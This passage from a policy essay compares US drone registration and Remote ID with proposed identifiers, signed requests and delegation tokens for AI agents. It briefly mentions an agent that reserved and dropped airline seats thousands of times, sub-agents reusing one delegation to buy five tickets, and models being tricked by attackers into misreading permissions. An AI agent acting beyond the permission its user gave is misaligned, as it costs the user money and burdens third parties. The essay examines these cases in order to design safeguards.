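Later estimates of the number of drones are much larger than the register. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), which a group of universities produced for the FAA, reproduces the agency's forecast. Its middle case is about 2.6 million drones in 2023 (1.78 million recreational and 842,000 commercial), rising to nearly 2.9 million in 2025. SkySafe's *Drone Manufacturers Fail FAA Remote ID Requirements* (2024) gives a higher figure of nearly 3.5 million drones in use and attributes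 it to the FAA without naming a document. SkySafe also runs a commercial drone-tracking network, so its figure deserves less weight.

By comparison, the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 837,513 registrations in November 2025: 453,635 commercial drones, 371,334 recreational flyers and 12,544 paper registrations. Only the commercial figures can be compared directly with the forecasts, because both count aircraft. The FAA's middle forecast for 2025 is 1,032,000 commercial drones, which would mean that 44% were registered. Its low forecast is 371,000, which would imply an impossible compliance rate of 122%.

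The register has also shrunk. The FAA told Congress that more than two million owners had registered by January 2021, well over twice the current total. Jonathan Rupprecht, the lawyer who had joined the challenge to the rule, accused the agency of dishonest counting. In *American drone registration decline*, Rupprecht (2021) interprets the numbers to mean that the FAA had been reporting every drone ever registered and switched to current registrations in February 2021. A post on the drone news site DroneXL (2021) noted that recreational registrations had fallen by 60% that month and commercial ones by 27%. Many registrations would have expired around then, about three years after Congress restored the rule. The post asked how many people knew they had to renew.

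NAPA's 1.1 million therefore probably included many people who had stopped flying. An unknown number of those whose registrations lapsed must have kept flying, which would break the rule without being counted in NAPA's estimate. ASSURE's sensors, mostly in Indiana, detected most drones in only one calendar month each, which suggests that owners lose interest or crash fairly soon, though they may also have flown elsewhere. An expiry date removes inactive entries from a register, but it also makes offenders of owners who forget to renew. Anyone designing a register of people who run AI agents would have to make the same choice, probably with more people who try the software for a month and give up.

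### Labels and software locks

NAPA blamed part of the gap on poor communication. Very few manufacturers mentioned registration on the box or on a slip inside it, and some noted that they sold the same package in many countries with different rules. Online shops often failed to mention registration, and some sent buyers to websites unconnected with the FAA. The FAA had considered making retailers register each buyer at the point of sale, but manufacturers and retailers found this too burdensome.

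The panel recommended that the FAA require a notice inside and outside every drone's box. It also wanted the agency to explore software locks that would keep a drone from flying until its owner indicated that they had registered and passed a knowledge test. Some manufacturers could already do this. Owners could lie to get past a lock that relied on their word, but it would still inform everyone who had never heard of the rule, at the time when they most wanted to comply.

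The FAA agreed with nine of NAPA's 19 recommendations, partly agreed with three and rejected seven, including the locks. It said that it could not require locks without new regulations, had not decided whether to write any, and would let manufacturers adopt them voluntarily. It accepted the labels, but in its response the FAA described only a safety statement that a 2016 law already required manufacturers to supply with each drone. NAPA had found that the FAA was not enforcing that law, so the agreement may not have changed much.

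China has since adopted the lock. According to Caixin's *China to Require Real-Name Registration for All New Drones* (2025), from 1 May 2026 a buyer must register a new drone under their real name before they can activate it. Huanqiu's news report *民航局发布两项无人机强制性国家标准* explains that a national standard governs how manufacturers' systems exchange data with the national register, so the lock can check the register instead of relying on what the owner declares. The lock suits a market where a few companies sell finished products, but it cannot stop someone from flying an unregistered drone they assembled from parts. Similarly, an AI provider could refuse an account to an unregistered operator but could not lock an open-weight model that the operator had already downloaded.

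### What happens to people who don't register

According to NAPA, the maximum fines as of 2020 were $27,500 in a civil case and $250,000 in a criminal one. A criminal conviction can also carry up to three years in prison, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*.

The FAA's usual response is far milder. It told Congress that it generally gives "remedial counseling" to anyone it finds flying an unregistered drone. It reserves fines for high-profile cases, such as a drone that gets in the way of a piloted aircraft or flies near a large crowd. From October 2014 to December 2019 the agency conducted 740 drone investigations, which led to 609 counselling sessions, 31 on-the-spot notices, nine training sessions and 91 other actions. It also issued 54 warning notices, nine letters of correction and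 67 civil penalties, and suspended or revoked four certificates. These figures cover breaches of every drone rule, so the FAA must have issued fewer than 67 fines for failing to register, or fewer than about 13 a year.

In 2018 the FAA recorded 2,428 drone events, mostly unconfirmed sightings, and obtained information about the operator in 77 of them (3%). A drone's registration number is too small to read in flight. Most drones must now broadcast an identifier, called Remote ID, which is meant to solve this problem. A police officer who had the registration number could not look it up directly and had to telephone one of 13 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also worked on matters such as drug smuggling.

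The register has been more useful for contacting drone owners. The FAA has emailed registered owners to keep them away from wildfires in California, a hurricane, the Super Bowl and the World Series. NAPA considers this a success, although owners may ignore the emails and unregistered owners do not receive them. The system is also cheap to run. The FAA collected $1.25 million in drone registration fees in the 2019 fiscal year. The fee is $5, the same amount the FAA has charged to register any aircraft, including airliners, since 1966.

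### Is it worth $5 to register?

Suppose registration costs $5 and the FAA fines every unregistered owner it catches $1,000. An owner who considers only the fee and the fine should register if the chance of being caught during the period the registration would have covered is more than 0.5%, because the expected fine is then more than $5. If the owner also values the time it takes to fill in the form at $5, the break-even chance doubles to 1%.

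However, the FAA may not fine everyone it catches. If it fines only one in ten, the expected fine falls to $100, and the chance of being caught has to exceed 5% for registration to be worth the $5 fee. If it only counsels them, the expected fine is zero, and an owner has no financial reason to register before being caught, however likely that is.

The enforcement figures allow a rough check on *p*. The 740 investigations come to about 141 a year, or 423 over the three years that a registration lasts. Even if all of these had concerned unregistered drones, they would amount to 0.4% of NAPA's lower estimate of 110,000 such drones and 0.2% of its upper estimate. The chance per owner would be higher because some people own several drones, but many of the investigations must have involved registered pilots or other offences, which probably lowers it by more. Even a $1,000 fine in every investigation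 would barely have justified paying the fee, if at all. A fine at the civil maximum of $27,500 in every investigation would have justified it, since the break-even chance of being fined would be about 0.02%.

The FAA had recorded more than a million recreational registrations by 2020, although an owner who weighed the $5 fee against the likely fine would not register. Most of these owners cannot have been making that comparison. Some may have overestimated the risk of a penalty because they had heard about the maximum penalties but not the counselling. Others presumably register because it is the law and costs little. None of the people NAPA interviewed considered the fee a barrier.

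If so few owners make a calculated decision about registering, then many of those who fail to register have probably never heard of the rule or forgot to renew. Counselling makes sense for them, and labels and locks would reach more of them than bigger fines. But ignorance may not explain every case. Recreational flyers must also pass a safety test called TRUST. DroneXL (2022) reported 220,891 TRUST certificates and 529,820 recreational registrations in March 2022. By November 2025 there were 1,226,168 certificates, while recreational registrations had fallen to 371,334. Anyone who has taken the test has had some contact with the FAA's rules. However, certificates accumulate while registrations expire, and many of those who took the test may fly drones too light to need registering. About a third of the drones that ASSURE detected were in the lightest class.

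A survey of unregistered owners could show why they do not register, but the FAA draws its annual sample from the people on its registers. Any agency that registers AI operators would be tempted to do the same, because it would have their email addresses. It would then learn almost nothing about why other operators do not register.

### The UK and Beijing

The United Kingdom requires the person responsible for a drone to have an operator ID, and whoever flies it must pass an online test to get a flyer ID, though one person often holds both. In NAPA's 2020 comparison, the UK charged £9 and could fine people £1,000. Even if everyone caught were fined, registering would save a British owner money on average only if the chance of being caught were above 0.9%. For Canada, where the fee was $5 and the fine for not registering was up to $5,000, the same calculation gives 0.1%. The British system's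 advantage is that people must learn some of the rules to pass the test and fully comply, but this doesn't help those who don't know the system exists.

Beijing has banned private drones within the city, but the ban does not cover the rest of China. Caixin's *Beijing to Impose Sweeping Drone Sales Ban From May 1* (2026) describes how the city first stopped sales and rentals on 1 May 2026 and gave existing owners three months to register under their real names with the local police. Owners could keep the drones they registered. China Daily's *Beijing tightens citywide drone restrictions* (2026) reports that the authorities finished registering them on 31 July. On 13 September, the city announced that it would ban possession as well.

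Beijing's ban on owning drones took effect on 15 November across the whole municipality, which covers about 16,400 square kilometres. The Straits Times' *Drone ownership ban comes into force in Beijing over security concerns* (2026) links the ban to fears about airspace safety after a small plane hit the city's tallest skyscraper in June, killing the pilot and injuring 13 people. Owners had to sell their drones, scrap them or send them out of the city, and the government offered subsidies of 100 to 3,000 yuan (about $15 to $450) for each drone they gave up. Anyone who still has one risks a fine and confiscation. Organisations can get exemptions for work such as emergency rescue and scientific research. According to ABC News' *Beijing bans drone possession in the city* (2026), people elsewhere in China can still fly drones outdoors if they register.

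Beijing had required owners to register their drones in order to keep them, but registration protected owners for less than seven months. It also gave the police a list of people to inspect. An owner deciding whether to register has to consider what the government might later do with the list, which the $5 calculation leaves out.

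## Remote ID, the identifier that drones broadcast

In January 2021, five years after it opened the drone register, the FAA adopted the Remote ID rule so that police and other officials could identify drones in flight. The broadcast includes a serial number that the FAA can look up and, if the equipment is built into the drone, the pilot's position. The rule places much of the duty on manufacturers, who must build this equipment into the drones they sell.

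### What a drone has to broadcast

The technical requirements are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 89—Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). They cover drones that people have registered or should have registered, so drones of 250 grams or less that people fly only for fun are generally exempt. From take-off to shutdown, a drone with built-in equipment must send at least one message a second containing:

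- its serial number, or a substitute code called a session ID;
- the latitude, longitude and altitude of the control station, meaning the place where the pilot is;
- its own latitude, longitude and altitude;
- its velocity;
- the time;
- whether it is in an emergency.

The horizontal positions must be accurate to within 100 feet 95% of the time, which is close enough to send an officer to the right corner of a park. The signal uses a non-proprietary format and frequencies compatible with phones and other personal devices, so members of the public can receive it too. They normally can't use the serial number to find the owner's name, because the FAA does not generally publish its register of drone owners. The serial number is therefore a pseudonymous identifier, in the terms used earlier for agents.

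It gives limited privacy, however, because a drone's serial number does not change between flights. A neighbour who recorded the broadcasts could tell that the same drone took off from the same garden every Sunday. A session ID could make this harder, but *Remote Identification of Drones*, an FAA guidance page last updated in March 2025, still describes session IDs as something pilots may be able to choose "in the future".

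The drone has to test its equipment before each flight and must be unable to take off if it is not broadcasting. If the broadcast fails in the air, the pilot must land as soon as practicable. The manufacturer must design the drone to resist tampering, declare to the FAA that it complies, let the agency inspect its facilities and pay for regular independent audits. It must also tell the FAA and the public within 15 days about any defect that stops a drone from complying. These duties are much heavier than filling in a form, as a drone's owner does, but there are far fewer manufacturers than owners.

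### Add-on modules and flying areas

Owners of drones without built-in equipment can comply by attaching a small broadcast module or by flying in an "FAA-recognized identification area", typically a model aircraft club's field.

| | Built-in equipment | Add-on module | Recognised area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier in the broadcast | the drone's serial number or a session ID | the module's serial number | no broadcast |
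| Position of the person | where the pilot is now | where the drone took off | no broadcast |
| If the equipment fails before take-off | the drone cannot take off | the pilot must not take off | not applicable |
| Extra limits on the flight | none in Part 89 | the pilot must be able to see the drone | the pilot must be able to see the drone, and both must stay inside the area |

The police therefore learn less from a module, since the pilot may have left the take-off point. A module also does not reliably identify a particular drone, because hobbyists are allowed to move one module between several drones if they list each drone under the module's serial number.

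Only educational institutions and FAA-recognised clubs can apply for a recognised area, so someone who belongs to no club cannot nominate the field where they fly. Approval lasts 48 months, and the FAA can withdraw it on safety or security grounds. The FAA also lets some operators fly without Remote ID for aeronautical research, and may do so for drone light shows.

The eCFR's *Subpart B—Operating Requirement* requires owners to include in their registration the serial number of whichever equipment they use. Without that entry, the broadcast cannot be matched to a name.

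### The internet requirement that the FAA dropped

The FAA's original proposal, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019), would have required drones to report over the internet as well as by radio. A drone would have sent its details, for instance over a mobile phone network, to a service provider that made them available online. The final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), dropped the internet requirement. According to the GAO's *Drones* (2024), the FAA acknowledged that it had not anticipated many of the difficulties.

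Someone who wants to identify a drone must therefore have a receiver within range while it is flying. ASSURE, the university group behind the drone traffic study cited earlier, puts the range at about ten miles or less and notes that the country has no consolidated network of receivers. This limits enforcement, but also means Remote ID does not automatically create a national record of where everyone flies.

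Companies that want to fly drones out of the pilot's sight would have found the internet system useful for managing traffic. Commercial operators' representatives told the GAO that radio broadcasts were not enough for this, and that the industry was generally unwilling to develop an internet system alongside the compulsory broadcast. The FAA told the GAO in May 2026 that a forthcoming rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight would provide a way forward. The draft rule requires built-in Remote ID and does not accept add-on modules.

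The FAA also had to postpone enforcement. Manufacturers had until 16 September 2022 to comply, and the agency said it might overlook breaches for another three months. Pilots had until 16 September 2023. That month the FAA conceded that compliance "may prove difficult or impossible" for many of them by the deadline, and said it might take no action over breaches up to 16 March 2024. That grace period has ended, so drones that don't broadcast now must have some other reason.

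### From a broadcast to a name

Suppose an officer receives a broadcast from a drone hovering over a school. If the drone has built-in equipment, the officer can go to the pilot's position given in the message and talk to the pilot without knowing their name or checking the register. If the pilot has left, the officer needs to find out who owns the drone. As of early 2024, officers did this by sending the serial number to one of the FAA's law enforcement assistance agents, who checked whether the drone was registered and supplied the owner's details.

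There were 25 of these agents nationwide in January 2024, and FAA officials told the GAO that the agents typically replied within 48 hours. Drone flights usually last less than 35 minutes, according to ASSURE, so the reply would normally arrive long after the drone had landed. All seven law enforcement agencies that the auditors asked said they needed the information in real time. One large city's police force had expected direct access to it once the rule applied to pilots.

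Many police officers may not have used Remote ID enough to notice the delay. The tribal, state and local agencies that the GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID and had received nothing from the FAA on how to use it. One agency said that Remote ID could help but that it did not know how to use the system in practice. The FAA had produced videos and web pages for police, mainly about starting their own drone programmes, and had focused its Remote ID work on manufacturers. The GAO chose its 23 law enforcement and drone groups partly because they had served on FAA committees, so they are not a representative sample. I expect such groups to know more than an ordinary police department.

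The FAA also had to change its privacy rules. Its notice on registration records had let it share them with police only for its own enforcement or in response to a formal written request. Since 8 September 2023 it can also share them when they are relevant to any breach of the law that the agency receiving them investigates. Police can therefore use details that owners provided under an aviation safety rule for other purposes, though this is a much smaller change than Beijing's.

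The GAO has since recorded some progress on its four recommendations. By January 2026 the FAA had built an interface called DiSCVR that lets authorised users retrieve registration details, and had agreed to let parts of the Department of Homeland Security use it. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and has no direct access. Homeland Security was developing a police app that would connect to the interface, and expected to finish it by the end of August 2025. The GAO asked about progress in January 2026 and had not received a reply when it last updated its page.

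The GAO also considers its recommendation that the FAA help local police use Remote ID to have been carried out. Its evidence is slides from a March 2026 conference in Williamsburg, Virginia, where FAA staff demonstrated an app that shows registration data for drones flying nearby. One conference session is weak evidence that officers around the country can now use Remote ID.

### How many registrations list the equipment

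The best adoption figures come from the FAA, which gave them to ASSURE in April 2025 for a study known as A50.

| | Commercial | Recreational |
|---|---|---|
| One registration covers | one device | one flyer |
| Registrations | 415,095 | 456,169 |
| Registrations listing Remote ID equipment | 207,665 (50.03%) | 139,166 (30.51%) |
| Share of these with built-in equipment | 81.26% | 76.18% |
| Share of these with an add-on module | 18.74% | 23.82% |

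These are entries in a register, though some press reports described them as drones that had been observed broadcasting. An owner who lists a serial number may never fly the drone, or may fly it with broadcast equipment that has stopped working.

The percentages also don't measure compliance directly, and could understate or overstate it. They may be too low because some owners without the equipment fly only in recognised areas, which is legal, or have stopped flying. Others may have a compliant drone but an outdated entry, since an owner who once answered "No" to the question about Remote ID has to change the record. The figures may be too high because they leave out everyone who never registered, and these people are unlikely to be more careful about Remote ID than those who did. A hobbyist's registration may also cover several drones, only one of which has the equipment.

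Remote ID receivers alone cannot measure the compliance rate. ASSURE's sensors recorded 5,171 flights between November 2023 and November 2024, including one in which a drone hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis, but they detected these drones by their Remote ID signals. A drone that sends no signal does not appear in the data, so an area where nobody complied would show no flights. Measuring compliance would require counting all the drones in an area by another method, such as radar or cameras, and checking how many were broadcasting. ASSURE's follow-up project, A83, is due to collect data more widely and study the range of Remote ID, interference with its signals and gaps in coverage. That should show how much the receivers miss among drones that broadcast, but it will not count drones that don't broadcast unless it adds another detection method.

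### The effect of building it in

Most registrations that list Remote ID equipment list the built-in kind, which comes with recent drones. Few owners without it seem to have added a module. If each registration in the FAA's figures lists only one kind of equipment, about 39,000 (16%) of the roughly 246,000 commercial registrations without built-in Remote ID listed a module. For recreational flyers, it was about 33,000 (9%) of roughly 350,000.

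An audit by Rupprecht Law found a far lower share in one part of the commercial market. In December 2025, Jonathan Rupprecht searched the FAA's older aircraft register, which gives each aircraft an "N-number", for drones made by DJI, XAG, EA Vision and Talos. Remote ID serial numbers begin with a code for the manufacturer, so he compared each registered serial number with the codes in manufacturers' declarations to the FAA. Of 7,459 registrations, 4,630 did not match the drone manufacturer's code for built-in equipment. Of those, 18 matched the code of a company that makes add-on modules, and the other 4,612, or 61.83% of all the registrations, appeared not to comply.

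This sample cannot support a national estimate. Rupprecht chose the four manufacturers that come up most often in the firm's work, which includes crop-spraying drones, and left out the FAA's online system, where most owners register. EA Vision had no declaration on file, so none of its drones could count as having built-in equipment. Some labels in the summary give a total of 4,757, which does not fit the other figures, although the percentages are correct for 4,630 and 7,459. A matching code shows only that the serial number begins correctly, so some of the drones that passed may not comply.

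The audit could also overstate the number of drones that don't broadcast. Rupprecht thinks many owners assume the manufacturer has taken care of everything and register the number on the airframe instead of the Remote ID number. A drone registered this way may still broadcast, but a police officer who looked up its broadcast number would find no owner. A built-in identifier can therefore be traced to the owner only if the owner registers the right number.

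Rupprecht proposes that the FAA check earlier. The agency already approves particular models for some kinds of commercial work, and it could refuse any model whose manufacturer has not declared built-in Remote ID. Its registration staff could also reject serial numbers that don't start with a valid code. Either check would presumably take much less work than finding thousands of owners afterwards. An online form could check serial numbers automatically, and a form for registering AI agents could do the same with their identifiers if providers issued them in a standard format.

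The evidence favours putting the duty on manufacturers, but it does not show how large the effect is. Nobody randomly assigned drones to have built-in equipment, and people who buy new drones may be more likely to keep their registrations up to date. Still, many drone owners evidently do nothing, and their drones will have an identifier only if the system is built in rather than added as a module.

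### The 2026 World Cup

The football World Cup in June and July 2026 was the largest test so far of American efforts to find drones and their pilots. The FAA imposed nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions over stadiums, fan festivals, team hotels and training sites. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026) reports that federal agencies seized more than 700 drones in the 11 US host cities. *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (Putman, 2026) reports that the FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the restricted zones. If those included every seized drone, the agencies seized roughly 44% of the drones detected. The share seems to have been lower at first. AVweb's *World Cup Drone Violations Draw Federal Response* cites Homeland Security figures of 145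 incursions and 39 seizures, or 27%, at eight venues in the first six days.

It is not clear from these figures how many drones Remote ID helped to find. CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, lists radar, radio sensors and cameras among the agencies' other equipment. The Miami Herald's *Inside the FBI's battle to keep drones out of World Cup sites* adds thermal detectors and sensors that recognise the sound of a drone's motors. According to the Herald, the radio sensors could identify a drone's make, model, registered operator and take-off point. Neither account mentions Remote ID. It could have supplied some of this information, but some counter-drone systems get information by reading the link between a drone and its controller.

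An arrest in Atlanta is the case that most suggests agents used Remote ID to find an operator. On 12 June a command post detected a drone near the fan festival in Centennial Olympic Park. Skores's *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events*, citing the criminal complaint, reports that tracking systems gave agents the operator's precise GPS coordinates and that they found a man flying a drone there. Built-in Remote ID broadcasts the operator's location, but the complaint, as Skores describes it, does not name the system that provided the coordinates. In four Houston cases, the Justice Department's *Four charged for violating national defense airspace during FIFA fan festival* says only that officers observed the drone or established who was flying it.

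The register seems to have mattered less, since officers identified two pilots who had not registered their drones. One was a Houston defendant accused of a two-minute flight to film a church, and the other was a man whom the Justice Department charged over a flight near the stadium in the Dallas area. A drone with built-in equipment broadcasts its factory serial number and the pilot's position whether or not it is registered, so an officer who is close enough can find an unregistered pilot. The need for speed also favoured using the broadcast, as officials running the defence estimated that they had about 90 seconds to make a decision.

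The World Cup is better evidence that broadcasting a location is useful than that identifiers in general are. AI agents have no pilot within walking distance. A website that received an identifier from a misbehaving agent would depend on the record linking that identifier to an operator, which was the slowest part of the drone system.

Most of the people caught were hobbyists who had not checked the rules, and the Herald reports that they were usually very surprised when agents turned up. Remote ID works well for finding such people because they have no reason to avoid it. It protects much less against a deliberate attacker, which is one reason the agencies also needed radar.

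The seized drones could provide some evidence about compliance. DroneDJ (2026) reported that investigators were expected to examine them for flight logs and ownership records. If the FBI also checked how many had working Remote ID and a matching entry in the register, it could calculate a compliance rate for more than 700 drones whose owners had not volunteered for a survey. The rate would cover only people caught flying in restricted airspace, but it would still be better than the current figures.

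### Home-built drones

Many hobbyists build their own drones, particularly for racing, in which pilots steer by a live video feed. Part 89 worried them because it forbids anyone to "produce" a drone for use in American airspace without built-in Remote ID. Pilot Institute's *Remote ID Rules for Home-Built FPV Drones* points out that this rule, taken alone, would have required hobbyists to design a system that grounds the drone whenever the broadcast fails. The audits and declarations of compliance would have been an even greater burden.

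The FAA exempted home-built drones from Remote ID's production requirements. It defines them as drones that an individual built solely for education or recreation, so the exemption does not cover someone who builds drones to sell or to use for paid work. To fly a home-built drone that weighs more than 250 grams, the builder must still add a Remote ID module or fly in an area the FAA has recognised for drones without Remote ID.

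Rupprecht Law mentions racers who object to the weight of a module, or who find that its signals interfere with their controls or video. Only people with a recognised area nearby can avoid these problems by flying there. The burden on home builders is still fairly modest, because they can buy a module that someone else has designed and certified.

People who run AI agents on their own computers are like people who build their own drones. A rule could exempt them from the duties of a commercial provider and still require their agents to carry an identifier. To work like the drone rule, it would need an equivalent of the module, an identifier that individuals could obtain without a provider and attach to their own software. It might also need places where agents could operate without one, such as test websites. However, a self-hosted agent would still run without an identifier, just as a home-built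 drone still flies if its owner never buys a module.

### A broadcast that receivers cannot verify

Part 89 requires equipment to correct transmission errors and resist tampering. It does not require authentication, a way for a receiver to check that a message came from the drone whose serial number it contains. Error correction repairs messages garbled by interference, but it cannot show that the sender was honest. Signed identifiers, which some AI agents already use, are designed to provide authentication.

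How much this matters depends on how the police use the message. An officer who uses it to find a pilot can compare the number with the one on the drone and will soon notice if something is wrong, but an investigator who has only a recording from the previous week can't. If the recorded number belongs to an innocent owner, they might have to prove where their own drone was at the time. A recorded broadcast is a reasonable basis for contacting somebody, but should not be enough on its own to fine them.

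### RaceDayQuads v. FAA

Tyler Brennan and his company RaceDayQuads, a racing drone retailer in Orlando, challenged the rule in March 2021, before it took effect. Rupprecht, who had also joined the fight against the register, argued their case. Rupprecht Law's *RaceDayQuads LLC v. FAA* complains that the Academy of Model Aeronautics, the main association of model flyers, did nothing to help. The academy's clubs could apply for recognised areas, so its members may have had less to lose from the rule than pilots who flew alone.

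The petitioners' main privacy claim was that Remote ID amounted to "constant, warrantless governmental surveillance" and violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. Bloomberg Law's *FAA Rule Requiring Remote ID of Drones Deemed Constitutional* (2022) reports that they feared police could use the broadcasts to follow pilots continuously. They also argued that the rule intruded on the curtilage, the area immediately around a home, which has much of the home's own protection under American law. A broadcast from a back garden reveals that somebody is there. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Drone Remote ID Rule* reports that they separately claimed the FAA had made the rule arbitrarily.

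The D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected the challenge in *Brennan v. Dickson* on 29 July 2022. Under the Fourth Amendment, the petitioners first had to show that pilots had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that pilots generally have none in the location of their drone systems during flight, so requiring the broadcast was not a search. The court reasoned that a drone flight "in the open air" can hardly be private, as quoted in Mondaq's *DC Circuit Finds FAA's Remote ID Drone Rule Does Not Constitute*. It also gave weight to the risks that drones pose to air traffic, public safety and national security, according to AVweb's *Court Upholds Remote ID For Drones*.

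This reasoning is weakest when applied to the pilot's location. Anyone can see a drone in the sky, but the pilot may be behind a fence several streets away, and passers-by would not know where without the broadcast. The court applied its reasoning to the whole "drone system", which includes the controls. That is reasonable for a pilot in a public park, but less clearly so for one in a walled garden.

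The decision leaves room for later challenges to how the government uses the information. The law review comment *Brennan v. Dickson* (2023) notes that the petitioners challenged the rule "on its face", meaning they attacked the rule itself and not its use against a particular person. Losing such a challenge does not normally prevent someone from objecting to a specific use. For example, a pilot could still argue that police broke the law by storing months of broadcasts from a private garden and using them to work out when the family was home. The word "generally" in the court's holding also allows for exceptions.

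The FAA's decision to drop internet reporting probably made the rule easier to defend, because reporting every flight to a service provider would have looked much more like the constant surveillance the petitioners described. An identifier for AI agents could raise that problem again. Unlike a drone flight, an agent's dealings with a pharmacy or an employment lawyer happen out of public view, and the companies that issue or check its identifier might be able to keep a record of them.

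## How an AI agent could carry an identifier

A drone broadcasts the same few facts to everyone within range, but an AI agent usually deals with one website at a time, so it can send each one different information. A bank needs much more information about the agent than a train timetable site does. Designers have to decide who issues the identifier, what information comes with it and how a website can check that it is genuine.

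### What the identifier would contain

Chan and colleagues propose an ID with two parts. The first is an identifier, a code that combines a name shared by every copy of the system with a number unique to one instance. The second is a set of facts about the instance, which the ID can contain or link to. These facts could include past incidents, safety test results, the instance's current instructions, and the IDs of related instances.

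The provider would issue the ID. It can easily assign a new one whenever a user opens a new chat, but some cases are less clear. Chan and colleagues suggest that a saved session should keep its ID when the user reloads it. If she asks for a second version of an answer and continues both conversations, each should get its own ID, linked to the original. Providers will still miss some instances. For example, if someone writes a program that combines the output of two instances, the provider may not know the combination exists.

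Their tentative list of what providers should attach consists of documentation of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and the IDs of any instances that it came from or created. It omits the user's name. They think attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only when the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system deals with critical infrastructure, and that perhaps only government authorities should be able to read it. A website would receive the ID with the agent's request, while an auditor or regulator might get it later from the website's records. Restricting access gives limited protection because anyone who receives a name can pass it on.

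A genuine ID can also link to outdated information. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, the document that describes the model and its risks. An ID that linked to the card would have given websites a description of an older version.

### Signatures and delegation

A website cannot trust a code just because an agent sends it, since anyone could copy or invent one. Most proposals therefore rely on digital signatures. The signer has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Software uses the private key to calculate a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the message and the key, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of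 computing. A signature does not hide the message. It also does not show who holds the private key, so the website needs other evidence linking the key to a company or person.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, use signatures to let a website check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that this person has permitted what it is trying to do. They build on OpenID Connect, the standard behind many of the buttons that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The agent would have three "tokens", which are small signed records:

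- The user's ID token comes from the company that holds her login account and contains information about her. Everyday logins already use it.
- The agent's ID token describes the agent. It may hold only an identifier, or add documentation and known limitations, such as being unable to process video.
- The delegation token connects the other two. The user signs it, and it lists what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a website can check whether she has withdrawn it.

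The user must first register the agent with the login company. Her agent's provider could do this automatically, so she might become a registered operator without noticing.

Writing the permission is harder than signing it. South and colleagues do not consider it safe to let a model interpret a rule about "sensitive data", because the phrase is ambiguous and an attacker may trick the model. They prefer fixed rules, enforceable by ordinary software, about which files, accounts and websites the agent can reach. A model could turn a user's plain-English instruction into draft rules for the user to approve, but people who get too many approval requests start agreeing without reading them. Fixed rules also miss problems that nobody anticipated. In the earlier example of an agent that reserved and dropped airline seats thousands of times, permission to reserve seats would have allowed every reservation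 unless it also limited their number.

### What a signed web request proves

Web Bot Auth is a draft standard for signing the requests that automated programs send to websites. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing it. The September 2026 version is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). Meunier works for Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for their owners, and Major works for Google.

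The agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address. Each request includes that address, a signature and the time when the signature expires. The website fetches the keys when it first needs them and keeps a copy for later requests. The address serves as the identifier, which a website can log and use to slow down, allow or block requests, much as it does now with computers' IP addresses.

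A valid signature proves only that somebody holding a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major make clear that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The draft does not cover delegation or the identity of users. It is meant for honest clients that want websites to recognise them, so it does not stop a provider from abandoning one address and starting again at another.

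A person who runs an agent at home could also sign its requests by publishing a key on any website that lets her host a file. This is similar to the add-on module that hobbyists can fit to home-built drones. But Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person makes that person easy to track. The home operator would be the only one using her address, whereas a customer of a large provider may share one with millions of others. An operator who values privacy therefore has a good reason not to sign, even if she has nothing to hide from the websites she visits.

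### Buying the ticket

The woman who wants to fly to Lisbon for under 300 euros could use an agent that combines delegation tokens with signed requests. Her purchase might then go as follows.

1. She logs in with her usual account, and the agent's provider registers the agent with the login company.
2. She approves the purchase of one return ticket to Lisbon, leaving on 12 June, for at most 300 euros, with the permission to expire on Friday at midnight. Her phone signs the delegation.
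3. The agent compares fares. The provider signs each request, so the airlines know whose product is visiting, but they do not yet see the delegation or her name.
4. The agent finds a fare of 280 euros and sends that airline the three tokens. The airline checks the signatures, confirms that the delegation refers to this user and this agent, makes sure that she has not withdrawn it, and compares its terms with the booking.
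5. The airline takes the payment and stores the delegation with the booking.

Suppose she complains three weeks later that the ticket is for 13 June. The stored delegation gives the correct date, so the airline should have rejected the booking and cannot easily blame her. If she had approved only "a ticket to Lisbon for under 300 euros", the record would show that the agent had stayed within its permission, and she would have to raise the matter with the agent's provider.

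The airline might have its own complaint about reservations that the agent made and dropped while comparing fares. At that stage, the airline had seen only the provider's signature. If each request had also carried an instance identifier, the airline could send it to the provider, which could find her account and warn her.

| Party | What it learns during the purchase | What it can supply after a complaint |
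|---|---|---|
| Login company | who she is, which agent she registered and possibly which websites check her tokens | whether the tokens were valid |
| Agent's provider | her account, her instructions and what the agent did | the account behind an instance |
| Airline | whose agent it is, what she permitted and the passenger's name | what the agent did on its website |
| Card company | the card, the airline and the amount | the payment record |

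Credentials that hide a person's name could let a shop that doesn't need it, such as one selling a download, check that she has given permission without learning who she is. An airline would still need the passenger's name.

### Sub-agents, stolen keys and missing identifiers

If the agent starts five sub-agents to search five airlines, linked identifiers can show where they came from, but cannot enforce a spending limit. If all five present the same delegation, each airline would see a valid permission for one ticket under 300 euros, and the woman could end up with five tickets costing nearly 1,500 euros. No single airline could detect this, so somebody who sees all the purchases, such as the card company, has to enforce the limit. Web Bot Auth does not solve this problem. It allows several signatures on one request, so a website can confirm that two agents handled it, but Meunier and Major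 specify that this does not show that one authorised the other.

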